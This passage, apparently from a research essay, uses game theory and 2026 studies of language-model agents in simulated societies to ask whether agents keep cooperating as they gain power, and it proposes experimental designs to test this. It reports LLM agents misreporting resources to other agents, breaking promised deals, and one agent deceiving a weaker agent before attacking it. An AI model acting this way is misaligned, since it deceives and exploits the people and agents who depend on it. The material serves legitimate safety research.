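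The students' behavior also differed considerably from the theory. With δ = 0.3, B rejected about half of the first offers, though the theory predicts no rejections. One reason is that A offered too little, an average of $0.56 in the first series and $0.63 in the second. The offers were moving towards the predicted $0.73, and Tingley attributes the larger differences in the second series to learning.

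In a separate experiment, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2009) also found that people were more likely to choose risky conflict as the future became more important. The experiment used a game in which the two sides' later positions depended on whether they had fought or settled.

In repeated games, a higher δ usually supports cooperation. It makes K more willing to care for D when power is fixed, but these results show that it can also make a foreseen loss of power more damaging to cooperation. Tingley's experiment shows that people who expect to lose power look ahead, at least after some practice. He used the same sudden shift in both groups and varied only δ, so the experiment can't show whether people would have reacted differently to a gradual shift. It also can't show whether a player who gains power turns on a partner who depends on that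 player.

### Why learning agents may stop too late

The simulations with artificial agents described earlier mostly compare levels of power rather than follow one agent as its power grows. Song and colleagues' language model gained administrator access partway through a run, but no other agent depended on it. An experimenter who wants to raise K's power during a run therefore has to consider how quickly K will adapt.

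Suppose K doesn't know w exactly. Each round, it gets a reading of what it could make alone and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards that reading. It then decides as if the estimate were permanent. The table compares this K with one that always knows the current w, when δ = 0.9 and D withdraws for good after a betrayal.

| How w changes | K knows w: stops in round | K learns slowly: stops in round | w when the slow learner stops |
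|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 0.1 a round without limit | 29 | 38 | 3.80 |
| Rises by 0.05 a round without limit | 58 | 67 | 3.35 |
| Rises by 0.1 a round to 3.2, then stays there | 29 | 42 | 3.20 |
| Jumps to 3.2 in round 1 | 1 | 23 | 3.20 |

The slow learner is as self-interested as the other K. But if w rises to 3.2 and the run ends after 40 rounds, the slow learner will have cared for D in every round, and an experimenter could easily conclude that it would do so at any level of power.

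Running the same ramp at two speeds can reveal this error. Halving the speed lowers the slow learner's stopping point by 0.45, from 3.80 to 3.35. The delay is roughly proportional to the speed, so subtracting another 0.45 gives 2.90, close to the true breakdown point. If K's stopping point doesn't depend on the speed, slow learning is unlikely to explain why K continued past 2.89.

### Designing the ramp

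A still safer method is to raise w in steps and pause at each level until K's behaviour stops changing. The experimenter should judge K by the last rounds of each pause. The steps can be large where a self-interested K should clearly cooperate, such as between 0 and 2, but should be small around 2.89. Ten rounds without change may still be too short a pause, because the slow learner in the last row of the table cares for D for 22 rounds after the jump and then stops.

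Regular pauses may allow the agents to predict the next step, especially if they are language models that can read the record of earlier rounds. The experimenter can make the pauses unpredictable by setting a minimum length and then giving each later round the same small chance of a step. If that chance is 5% and the step is 0.2, the possible step adds only 0.01 to the w that K should expect in the next round.

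The design also needs a matched sudden condition, in which w jumps to a level that the ramp reaches in steps. The experimenter can start both conditions from the same saved state and hold w at the final level for equally long. If K treats D the same way in both, its behaviour probably depends on the level of power. If K keeps caring for D only after the gradual rise, it may have carried over a habit from when it was weaker, or the ramp may have given it less time to learn what it could now do alone. More rounds at the final level would help separate these explanations.

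Finally, the experimenter can lower w and see whether K starts caring for D again at the level where it stopped. If the two levels differ, the system shows hysteresis, meaning K's behaviour depends on its past as well as its present power.

While w is being lowered, D must give K a chance to return to cooperation, so D cannot withdraw permanently after a betrayal. The experimenter could instead program D to withhold its goods for nine rounds and then try again. This weakens the threat only slightly, and a self-interested K now stops cooperating at w = 2.82 instead of 2.89.

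Slow learning is enough to produce hysteresis. With this D, the slow learner in the table still stops caring for D at w = 3.8 when w rises by 0.1 a round. If w later falls from 4 at the same speed, the learner's estimate stays too high, and it isn't ready to care for D again until w reaches 2.0. It may then have to wait for D's next attempt. If the experimenter pauses long enough at each level, both delays disappear and the two switching points coincide.

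A gap that remains despite long pauses has another cause. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium even at w = 0, so two agents that have stopped helping each other may never start again. If D is programmed to keep trying, K must be the one still refusing. A K that learns by trial and error may have stopped giving care altogether, so it never discovers that care would benefit it again. The experimenter can check this by forcing K to care for D for a few rounds at a low w and then letting it choose freely. If K continues to give care, the gap remained only because K had stopped trying it.

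## Simulated societies with one dominant agent

Three studies from 2026 placed language-model agents in small societies where some agents had much more power than others. The powerful agents were leaders who moved last, managers who could punish, and rich agents who could rob poorer ones. Only the rich agents' power grew during a run. None of the studies set out to make a stronger agent need the weaker ones less, the change that should end cooperation for advantage on path C.

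### The human experiment behind SovSim

One of the three, SovSim, takes its rules from a laboratory experiment with people. *Bosses and kings* (James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker, 2011) had 280 people play a game once in groups of four. In half of the conditions, the group owned a pool of $120, and each member could take up to $30 of it in steps of $3. Players earned a third of what they took, plus a quarter of what was left in the pool.

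Taking $3 therefore earned a player $1 but lowered everyone's share of the remainder by $0.75. The taker gained $0.25 overall, and the other three lost $2.25 between them. A group that took nothing earned $120 in total, while a group that emptied the pool earned $40.

In some groups, all four members were equals and chose at the same time. In others, three members chose first, and the fourth saw their choices before taking anything. If the fourth was a "boss", they could still take at most $30, but a "king" could take everything the other three, the "peasants", had left.

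*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, the SovSim paper, reports that in the 19 groups with a king, peasants each left an average of $13.41 of the $30 they could have taken, so a typical king found about $70 in the pool. Kings took $18.16 on average. There were no later rounds to protect, so a purely self-interested king would have taken all $70 and earned about $4.30 more, while each peasant would have lost about $13.

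A king needs to care only a little about the peasants to take nothing. Each extra dollar he takes raises his payoff by 1/12 of a dollar and lowers the peasants' payoffs by a total of 3/4 of a dollar. A king who values a dollar for them at more than a ninth of a dollar for himself (α > 1/9) should therefore take nothing. The average of $18.16 may combine a few kings who took everything with many who took little.

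In the other half of the experiment, each player started with $30 of their own and chose how much to put into a common fund. The payoffs and the king's options were equivalent, yet kings took an average of only $0.63. Kings with the same power behaved very differently depending on who had owned the money at the start, a difference that no measure of power would detect.

### SovSim: equals, bosses and kings

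SovSim extends the game to up to 12 rounds, with the same language model playing all four agents. The pool starts at $120 and the payoffs are the same. After each round, the remaining money doubles, up to a maximum of $120, but if less than $12 is left, the pool is permanently lost. The pool therefore refills completely if the agents leave at least $60.

The study compares four conditions:

- Four equals choose at the same time, and each may take up to $30.
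- A boss moves last and sees what the others took, but has the same $30 limit.
- A king moves last and may take everything that remains.
- A king with the same rights also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may lie about it.

The table shows how many of five runs lasted all 12 rounds. The last column gives the average share of the remaining pool that the king took each round when it could not misreport.

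| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may misreport | King's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 26% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Grok-4.1 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 48% |
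| Gemma-3-27B | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 15% |

The paper's main results come from the first six models. Their survival rate, the share of runs that lasted to the end, was on average 53.3% lower under a boss than among equals, 76.7% lower under a king and 86.7% lower under a king who could misreport. Across these three conditions, the leader's average share of the remaining pool rose from 31% to 56% to 65%.

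The models differ so much that few are close to these averages. GPT-4o and Gemini-3.1-Flash preserved the pool in every run under a king, while seven of the other nine models never did.

Each condition also had only five runs, and these may not be fully independent. The main experiments used the setting that makes a model's answers most predictable, and in some conditions all five runs lasted equally long. With more random answers, GPT-4o's pool survived under a king in four of five runs instead of all five.

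The king's average share can also be misleading. Llama's king took $60 of the $75 left in the first round, or 80%. It took nothing in the second round, when the peasants had left almost nothing, so its average share was 40%.

### What a self-interested king would do

In the runs that survived, the kings played by GPT-4o and o3 took little in the early rounds and a large share only in the last one. GPT-4o's king took roughly $15 to $20 a round through round 11 and about $75 in round 12. In its reasoning for the final round, it wrote that there was "no need to consider sustainability or regeneration".

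A self-interested king that plans ahead would do almost the same. Suppose the peasants take $12 each, as GPT-4o's peasants often did, leaving $84. The king can take $24 and leave $60, and the pool will be full again in the next round. This earns the king 24/3 + 60/4 = $23 a round. Emptying the pool earns $28 once and nothing afterwards, so the king is better off doing that only in the last round.

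The last round is therefore the best test of whether the king cared about the peasants, and in that round GPT-4o's king took most of what was left. Its restraint in the first eleven rounds is weak evidence that it cared about them, though it usually left slightly more than the $60 needed to refill the pool.

Human annotators read samples of the agents' reasoning and labeled 90% of those from GPT-4o's king "prosocial" when the king could not misreport. But their definition included concern for joint outcomes, and a full pool benefits the king as well as the group. In round 11, the same king justified its restraint partly by its effect on long-term payoffs, a reason that an agent cooperating only for its own advantage could also give.

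*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* describes GPT-4o as the model closest to people, because its king took $17.40 in the first round and human kings took $18.16. But the human kings played only once, so their situation was more like GPT-4o's last round, in which its king took about four times as much as they did.

In the first round of one run, GPT-4o-mini's king took $72 of the remaining $78, which earned it $25.50 and destroyed the pool. Leaving $60 would have earned it $21 in that round and kept the pool full for the next. In its written reasoning, the king compared payoffs only within the current round. An agent this short-sighted behaves as if its discount factor were close to zero, and has no self-interested reason to cooperate at any level of power.

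Yet GPT-4o-mini also preserved the pool in all five runs among equals, where a short-sighted agent should take the full $30. One possible explanation, which the experiment doesn't test, is that a leader who moves last knows how much is left and can work out its payoff for each choice, while an equal has to think about what the others will do.

### Peasants who gave up first

When the pool collapsed under a king, the peasants had sometimes been the first to take too much. Peasants played by o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 often reasoned that the king would take whatever they left, so they took as much as they could. In the first round, o4-mini's peasants took an average of $27 each, leaving their king about $39.

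Gemini-3.1-Flash showed the opposite pattern. Its peasants took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, while its king did so in only one round in twelve, and the pool survived. The survival rate therefore depends on how both the king and the peasants behave. To measure the king's behaviour alone, an experimenter would have to program the peasants, just as the test of K's motives requires a programmed D.

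Across the six main models, pools lasted less time when kings and bosses took a larger share, with a correlation of −0.93. Part of this correlation follows from the rules, since a leader who empties the pool ends the run.

### Which kinds of power SovSim changes

A boss has the same eleven choices as a worker, from $0 to $30, but it has more information and moves last. Those differences alone halved the average survival rate, though most of the decline came from three of the six main models.

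A king who finds $84 in the pool has 29 choices instead of 11, and far more control over what the others receive. A boss that takes as much as it can lowers each peasant's payoff in that round by $7.50, while a king that does so lowers it by $21 and also destroys the pool. The right to misreport adds influence over what the peasants believe.

Across the six main models, the kings announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the size of the pool, which gives peasants a reason to take less. Misreporting increased the king's share and made payoffs less equal, but it shortened the pool's life by only 0.7 rounds on average, which was not statistically significant.

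None of these changes makes the leader less dependent on the others' restraint. If the other three each take $30 in the first round, the best any leader can do is take the last $30, which earns $10 and ends the game. The others can hold an equal, a boss or a king to this $10, so all three have the same minmax payoff. A king does have a stronger temptation to take the maximum, which earns a king $28 but a boss only $23.50 when $84 is left in the last round.

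Each agent also keeps the same power throughout a run, so SovSim can't show whether an agent that gained power would mistreat partners it had treated well while it was weaker.

An experimenter could study path C by making two changes to the same game. Each round would have a 90% chance of being followed by another, and a king that emptied the pool would receive a private income of w in every later round. If the peasants keep taking $12 each, a self-interested king chooses between $23 every round and $28 now followed by w in each later round. This is K's original choice with b = 28 and c = 5, so the king should preserve the pool until w passes $22.44. The experimenter could then raise w during the run and record the round in which the king empties the pool.

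### Managers who can punish

*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun et al., 2026) introduces the Hierarchical Game, which five agents play for 20 rounds. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and chooses how many to put in a shared pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally. Every token contributed returns 0.32 to each agent, so the contributor loses 0.68.

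One agent is the manager and can see what each worker contributed, while the workers see only the total. Each round, the manager can spend up to 10 tokens on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each punishment token lowers a worker's payoff by 3, and each reward token raises it by 3. The manager can therefore lower or raise one worker's payoff by up to 30, which gives it a range of control of 60.

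The manager also depends on the workers. A worker that contributes all 20 tokens raises the manager's payoff by 6.4, so four such workers add 25.6 a round. A worker gains 13.6 by contributing nothing, but the manager can more than cancel this gain by spending 5 tokens on punishment. If the punishment makes that worker contribute fully from then on, the manager recovers the 5 tokens in one round. In some versions, the agents elect a manager every five rounds, which gives workers leverage over a manager trying to keep the role.

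#### What a manager adds

Groups of Grok 3 agents cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% of the time with one. Cooperation among Qwen Plus agents rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on the type of manager. Permanent managers were the most effective, followed by elected managers and then by managers who rotated every round. An agent counted as cooperating if it contributed anything at all, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 100% without a manager even though it contributed only half its tokens.

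The comparison also mixes the effect of having a manager with the effect of communication, because only agents with a manager could send each other messages. In another experiment, agents could send messages but had no manager, and cooperation reached 95% for Grok and 62% for Qwen. Messaging may therefore account for much of the improvement that Seyedin and colleagues attribute to the manager's power to punish.

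Their experiment with mixed groups is a fairer test, because agents could send messages whether or not they had a manager. Removing the elected manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in the five mixtures that included Qwen, and by 0.5 points in the one that didn't. This suggests that a manager raises cooperation mainly when a group contains an agent inclined to give nothing, though each mixture was run only twice without a manager.

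With so few runs, chance can produce large differences. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment without messages or a manager, and 55.5% in another under the same conditions.

Managers could also influence workers without using their budgets. In a further experiment, a permanent manager played by one model supervised four workers played by another. The managers spent nothing on punishment or rewards in any of the six pairings. Claude workers contributed about 20 tokens each under a Grok manager but only 10 under a Qwen manager. The two managers had the same control over the workers, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps their messages or their own contributions.

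#### Salaries and broken deals

Agents competed more actively for the role of manager when it came with a salary of 5 tokens a round. The table shows how often each model privately offered favours for votes per 100 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one agent playing one round.

| Model | Without salary | With salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen Plus | 12.0 | 26.0 |
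| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok 3 | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

The salary makes the manager more dependent on the workers, because the manager has more to lose if they vote for someone else. It gives the manager no new power over them. If agents cooperate for advantage, one would expect the salary to lead to more offers.

Across all the experiments, agents kept only 18% of the deals that Seyedin and colleagues could trace from vote to reward. Voters broke 39% and managers broke 33%. These figures don't show that gaining power made agents less reliable, because voters broke their promises at least as often as managers did. Still, a manager that withholds a promised reward after winning votes has stopped cooperating once it has what it needed.

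#### Hidden punishment and elections without change

The researchers also varied who could see the punishments. In the public version, everyone saw whom the manager had punished and why. In the anonymous version, punished agents saw only that they had lost tokens. Agents sometimes contributed less than they had promised, and anonymity made this more common in four of the six models. The rate rose from 0% to 2.0% for Claude, 2.4% for GPT-4o and 4.3% for Grok, and from 4.2% to 7.3% for Gemini. It stayed at about 21% for Qwen and at 0% for DeepSeek.

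These figures measure lying about contributions. They don't show whether managers treated workers worse when nobody could see what they did, which matters more for a test of power.

Groups whose agents all ran the same model held 27 elections and never replaced their manager. Workers sometimes voted for challengers, but they split those votes among several candidates. In mixed groups, the manager changed in 4 of 48 elections, or 8.3%. At that rate, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing no change in 27 elections, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of group behave differently.

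If workers never replace a manager, the election may give them no power over the manager, or they may have had no reason to want a new one. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by copying a run, forcing the manager to punish loyal workers in one copy, and comparing the next vote in the two copies.

### Agents who can rob each other

In the third study, *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents can gain power through their own actions. The simulated community starts with 25 agents and three factories. Each agent begins with 7 to 9 units of resources, uses up about one a day, and dies if it doesn't have enough left. Agents can work, send messages, give each other resources, propose factory mergers and attack.

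The chance that an attack succeeds depends on the difference in wealth:

P(success) = 1/(1 + e^−(attacker's resources − target's resources)).

An attack succeeds 50% of the time against an equal, 88% against a target with 2 fewer units, and 12% against one with 2 more. If it succeeds, the target is eliminated and the attacker receives everything the target had. If it fails, nothing happens. An agent with 8 units that robs an equal will have 16, and its next attack on an agent with 8 is almost certain to succeed.

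The agents also have little need for each other at work. Under the study's production formula, an agent working alone in a factory receives 18% of that factory's maximum output, while each of eight workers receives 8%. Because every additional worker lowers the others' share, killing a co-worker raises an agent's daily income. An agent may still want allies for gifts, protection or the money to merge factories, but even agents of equal wealth have little self-interested reason to cooperate.

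#### Giving agents a value for power

The researchers varied the agents' motives instead of their power by adding a short statement of values to their prompts. One version told agents to value control over resources and people and to believe that "strength defines respect and survival". When every agent received this prompt, the population stayed well below its usual level. Runs with the prompt had more betrayal and deception, each with a correlation of 0.87, according to GPT-5's counts from the logs. They also had somewhat more cooperation, with a correlation of 0.67.

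The clearest attack on a weaker member happened under a different prompt, which told agents to reject benevolence and focus on their own advantage. One agent judged another to be a weaker target, sent it misleading messages to make it less wary, and then attacked. The prompt had told the agent from the start to disregard others, so although the attack resembles a treacherous turn, it isn't evidence that gaining an advantage in power made the model selfish. It does show that the model could recognise and exploit such an advantage when told to be selfish.

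These prompts could still be useful in a test of K's motives. In one case Zhang and colleagues describe, an agent told to value benevolence gave resources to another that asked for help. An experimenter could give K each prompt in turn and check that the test can distinguish the two versions. Sorting the community's attacks by how much richer the attacker was than its target could also provide evidence about growing power.

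### Prompts, role names and familiar games

GPT-4o took part in all three studies and behaved very differently in each. It preserved the pool as king in SovSim and offered no favours for votes in the salary experiment, but it also played the agent that deceived and attacked a weaker neighbour. The studies had different rules and instructions. SovSim's prompts explain the payoffs without giving agents a goal. The instructions in the community study tell agents what to value, and those in the Hierarchical Game tell every agent to maximise its own total earnings, so a selfish manager in that game may only be following instructions.

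SovSim tests whether its role names affect the results. A model playing a "king" might imitate greedy kings from its training data, so the researcher replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels such as "Agent D" and "Agent A". With the neutral labels, GPT-4o-mini's leader took 98% of the remaining pool, compared with 96% under the original names, and all five runs still collapsed. GPT-4o's leader took 30% under both sets of names, and all five runs survived.

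This is good evidence that the names did not drive the behaviour of those two models. It is weaker evidence about the other nine, including GPT-5, whose pool always survived under a boss and never under a king. Other wording may also matter. Before a king announces the size of the pool, its prompt says that the figure does not need to match the truth, which may explain some of the frequent lying.

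Changing the names also doesn't keep language models from recognizing the game, since they have probably read many accounts of shared resources and public goods, along with the standard predictions about them. One o4-mini peasant cited backward induction, the end-of-game reasoning described earlier, and predicted that everyone would take the maximum in every round. It may have been repeating a textbook argument instead of working out its own situation, since it did better in any run where the pool survived. An experimenter could check this by changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong, or by presenting the same rules as an unfamiliar story.

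Some changes of wording had little effect. Seyedin and colleagues told agents that the other players were humans, AI systems, a mixture or unknown, and five of the six models cooperated at least 96% of the time in every case. Rates that high left little room to detect an increase. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in their survey *AI Agent Behavioral Science* that context affects some models' strategic choices more than others', so a check on one model may not hold for another.

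The choice of models limits the findings too. The community study used GPT-4o, and a check with Mistral's mistral-medium-2505 produced similar population patterns. The Hierarchical Game used the six models in the salary table, and SovSim used the eleven listed earlier. None of the three studies covers the strongest models available in October 2026. SovSim's results give no reason to assume that newer models would be more restrained. Under a king, GPT-5's pools lasted an average of 3.8 rounds, while those of the older GPT-4o lasted all 12.

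## Which measures predict the end of cooperation

If K cooperates only for its own advantage, a useful measure should change when, and only when, that advantage disappears. The next table compares the measures at the start and end of each path, with δ = 0.9. It assumes that K can see where it is and whether D's shelter is standing. For POWER, each state K can bring about has an independent random reward between 0 and 1.

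| | Start | End of path A | End of path B | End of path C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option count | 4 | 64 | 8 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 6 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER | 0.80 | 0.985 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| K's range of control over D | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| D's leverage over K | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Does cooperation still pay K? | Yes | Yes | Only if D resists threats | No |

The first three measures rise most on path A, where K's reasons for cooperating don't change. On path C they stay the same, or rise by at most one bit if K can also see what it makes, even though K no longer benefits from cooperating. Only leverage correctly predicts whether cooperation will end on both paths. But on path B, leverage stays at 4 even if K can now get D's goods by threatening the shelter.

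Leverage also has to be large enough compared with what K saves by betraying D. For example, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* reports that in SovSim, the game in which language models share a pool of money, the pool survived less often under a king than under a boss, although the other agents could hold either leader to the same $10. A king who found $84 in the pool could gain $5 in that round by taking everything instead of a sustainable amount, while a boss could gain only $0.50. The paper attributes the breakdown largely to the lack of a cap on what kings could take.

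### Threats as a substitute for cooperation

Suppose on path B, K stops caring for D and threatens to destroy the shelter in any round when D withholds the goods. D then loses 1 if it supplies the goods and 7 if it refuses, so it supplies them. K receives 4 a round instead of the 3 it got from cooperating. If an experimenter forced D to withdraw, K's payoff would still fall by 4, so measured leverage doesn't change. But D would not choose to withdraw, so K loses nothing when it stops caring for D.

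*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models this kind of threat. An employer first chooses a level of "guns", meaning any means of coercion, including guards and the confiscation of identity papers. A worker who rejects the employer's terms receives ū − g, where ū is the value of the worker's outside option and g is the level of guns. For D, refusing was worth 0 and is now worth −7, so D will accept much worse terms than before. In the model, coercion works through the threat rather than its use, but the employer has to acquire the guns beforehand to make the threat credible.

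Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that coercion makes workers try harder but lowers total welfare. In a simulation, D's deliveries might therefore hold steady or rise after K stops cooperating, and an experimenter who counted only deliveries would miss the change. In their model, workers with better outside options are also coerced less, and workers invest too much in skills that improve those options. If D can learn, it might similarly build a second shelter out of K's reach and neglect its work for K.

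The stronger side can also coerce the weaker one by removing its alternatives. Dippel, Greif and Trefler's *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* studies 14 sugar-growing islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. In the paper's model, plantation owners make work outside the plantations less attractive by lobbying for policies such as evicting and jailing small farmers who occupy land without permission. K could do the same to D by fencing off the land where D might grow its own food.

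#### When the threat works

K's threat is strongest if D rebuilds the shelter before every round, because K can then repeat the threat and D loses 7 each time it refuses. If D can't rebuild the shelter, D can lose it only once. At δ = 0.9, supplying goods without care in every round adds up to a loss of 10, so D does better to refuse and lose 7. To keep the goods coming, K would have to offer at least a tenth of the usual care, which would still leave K with 3.9 a round. K also gains nothing by destroying a shelter that D can't replace, so D may not believe the threat.

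The encyclopedia article *Interpersonal Power* points out that withholding a reward is equivalent to imposing a penalty, which makes the two hard to tell apart. For D, losing care and losing the shelter are both losses. K, however, saves 1 by withholding care and nothing by destroying the shelter. K therefore has an immediate reason to withhold care but needs a strategy to profit from the shelter.

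The sociologist Linda Molm found a similar difference in a ten-year series of experiments. In *The structural determination of power use* (1997), she reports that people in every position rarely used coercion. She argues that a power advantage by itself leads people to use their power over rewards but not their power to punish. People with good alternatives withhold rewards from a partner just by dealing with someone else, but they have to punish deliberately. When she created conditions in which an advantage led people to punish, the two kinds of power had equivalent effects on how exchange was distributed.

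*Dependence and risk* (Molm, 1997) explains by risk and fear of loss why even people with a strong incentive to coerce seldom did so. A K that never threatens D may therefore be cautious rather than kind. However, *A theory of coercion in social exchange* (Molm, 2010) limits the theory to relations in which each side can both reward and punish the other. D can only withhold its goods, so K has less to fear than Molm's participants did.

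D's response is also uncertain. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* describes the evidence as mixed. In several laboratory experiments, aggression, or the capacity for it, deterred aggression from others, but aggression can also provoke revenge.

In a larger society, successful threats can also undermine cooperation among agents who never made threats. *Avoiding the bullies* (2021) models a population that follows a convention about who gives way in a conflict. When neither agent gives way, the higher-ranked one receives a payoff f. Once f is high enough, the top-ranked agents do better by fighting than by giving way, so they stop following the convention. If agents meet at random, the convention eventually collapses for everyone. Cooperation breaks down when the strongest agents can do well despite resistance, regardless of how many other things they can do.

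### What leverage must include

A measure of leverage should count only the help D would in fact withhold, given what K can do in return. Let v be the most K can get per round after a betrayal, whether by working alone, finding another partner or threatening D. Effective leverage is then b − v, and cooperation pays if

δ(b − v) ≥ c.

On path C, K has no threat and no other partner, so v equals w. On path B, v is 4 if D always gives in, so effective leverage is 0 even though K can make nothing for itself. If D gives in permanently with probability p and otherwise withdraws permanently, effective leverage is (1 − p)(4 − w). At w = 0 and δ = 0.9, K does better to keep cooperating if p is below about 0.72.

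Using a threat can also lower K's payoff, which may leave cooperation as the better way to get D's goods. Suppose K has to guard D's house in every round after the betrayal, which lowers K's payoff by m. Then v is 4 − m and effective leverage is m, so K does better to keep caring for D if m is at least 1.11.

To measure effective leverage, the experimenter can force K to betray D in a copy of the simulation, then train K to maximize its own payoff using any available action, including threats. D has to respond as it would in the original run. This copy replaces the one in which the dependents refuse all help no matter what K does.

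K may be able to exploit D without any weapon. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), agents that accounted for how others learn found policies that extorted naive learners, which did not account for this, into unfair cooperation. A naive D might likewise learn to keep supplying a K that gives very little care. D's effective leverage would then be low on every path, including path A.

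### What the other measures can add

To find effective leverage, an experimenter needs K's payoffs and discount factor and D's response to a betrayal, and may have to train K several times to get them. An option count requires none of this. For language models with no known reward function, a method such as EELMA can estimate effective empowerment from the text of past runs. An experimenter can therefore use these measures to find, with little work, where an agent's abilities have changed.

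A rise in an agent's option count may be an early sign that leverage is about to fall. Suppose agent K finds a field in round 10 but doesn't learn to farm it until round 30. Its option count rises in round 10, and leverage starts falling 20 rounds later. But K's count would rise just as much if it found a rocky hill, so it is safer to treat new options as a reason to measure leverage again. To test the option count as an early sign, the experimenter can check whether it and current leverage together predict later leverage better than current leverage alone.

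The range of control gives a more specific warning. When it rises from 3 to 10 on path B, K has gained a way to threaten D, so the experimenter knows to check how D would respond.

Measures of D's own options and payoffs also show losses that don't affect K's incentives. If K's threat succeeds, K's payoff rises from 3 to 4 while D's falls from 2 to −1. The bystander in Yang and colleagues' grid worlds had no leverage, because the assistant earned nothing from its help and the bystander never retaliated. The bystander still lost empowerment at rates that depended heavily on the assistant's abilities and objective, and leverage can't explain those differences. An experimenter needs to measure leverage to predict whether a self-interested K will cooperate, and D's payoffs and options to see how K's behaviour affects D.

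### An experiment to compare the measures

During a simulation, K's options, its control over D and D's leverage may all change together. A factorial experiment separates them by running every combination of the chosen settings. Molm's project began by comparing equivalent structures of reward and punishment power (Molm 2010, *The early research*). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a recent study of language models, offers a template. It varied the type of buyer, who made the first offer and how patient the two sides were, which gave 16 conditions. It ran each condition 15 times with each of nine models, or 2,160 negotiations in all, and compared the results with a known right answer, the equilibrium of the bargaining game.

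The experimenter can vary the number of places K can reach (4 or 64), K's access to the shelter, D's response to threats, and K's stand-alone payoff w. The table shows when a self-interested K should stop caring for D, assuming that δ = 0.9, making threats doesn't reduce K's payoff, and D rebuilds any shelter K destroys.

| Shelter and D's response | K's range of control over D | Effective leverage | K stops when w passes |
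|---|---|---|---|
| K cannot reach the shelter | 3 | 4 − w | 2.89 |
| K can destroy it, D never gives in | 10 | 4 − w | 2.89 |
| K can destroy it, D gives in with probability 0.5 | 10 | (4 − w)/2 | 1.78 |
| K can destroy it, D always gives in | 10 | 0 | No care even at w = 0 |

The last three rows have the same range of control but different predictions. If K behaves the same way in all three, the range may be the better predictor. If K stops cooperating at different points, as predicted, the difference must come from effective leverage. Each row should also give the same result with 4 places as with 64.

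With six values of w, such as 0, 1.5, 2.5, 3.1, 3.6 and 3.9, there are 48 conditions, or 720 runs per agent at 15 runs per condition. Fifteen runs are enough to detect a sharp change between conditions but not a small one, because a true rate of 50% could easily appear as 37% or 63%.

#### Agents with known motives

The experimenter should run the same conditions with agents whose motives are known. One should be purely self-interested, and another could value each unit of D's payoff at α = 0.2 of a unit of its own, so that it stops only when w passes 3.36 in the first two rows. A third, with α = 0.5, is expected to care for D in every condition. Including the agent under test, this makes 2,880 runs. If the known agents don't behave as predicted, the experimenter has to fix the experiment before drawing conclusions about K.

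The last row is a strict test of care, because a K that can already compel D to supply goods has reason to care for D only if α is above 1/3. The experimenter would have to raise w above 3.67 to make the test on path C equally strict. A successful threat therefore doesn't spoil the experiment, as long as the experimenter knows that the threat has removed D's leverage.

The caring agent must value D's payoff itself, not equality with D. In one experiment by Demir and colleagues, ten agents collected apples. Five of them received a reward of 1.5 per apple, and the other five received 0.5. When the researchers trained the agents to prefer equal rewards, the poorer agents reduced the gap by using a beam to remove richer ones from the game for a while. Under another method that penalised inequality, the poorer agents stopped moving. An agent that values equality could therefore harm others for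 reasons unrelated to power or self-interest.

#### Predicting runs in advance

Before testing K, the experimenter should estimate δ, b, v and c in separate runs and write down the predicted breakdown point, with a range that reflects the uncertainty in these estimates. For example, if δ is somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, the predicted breakdown point on path C is between 2.82 and 2.95. A breakdown at 2.9 would fit this prediction, but one at 3.3 would not.

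K needs enough information to work out its interests, such as the payoffs and the chance of another round, but shouldn't be told when cooperation stops benefiting it. The prompts in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* similarly explain the structure of the game without revealing the equilibrium strategy.

A fair comparison also requires held-out runs, which the experimenter doesn't use to develop the predictions. These should include different worlds as well as repeats of the same one. Suppose K stops in the first world when leverage falls below 1.11. In a second world, D's goods are worth 6 and caring for D lowers K's payoff by 2. A rule with a fixed leverage threshold of 1.11 would predict that K stops at w = 4.89. The full condition predicts 3.78, because K now saves twice as much by betraying D. A rule based on the number of places would predict no change.

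Each measure can then give a probability that K will care for D in each held-out run. The Brier score, a standard way of scoring forecasts, is the squared difference between that probability and the result, which is 1 if K cares for D and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if K cares for D and 0.64 if it doesn't, so a lower average is better. If option counts or empowerment score lower than effective leverage in new worlds, the theory behind the breakdown point is missing something important.

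### When cooperation fails although it pays

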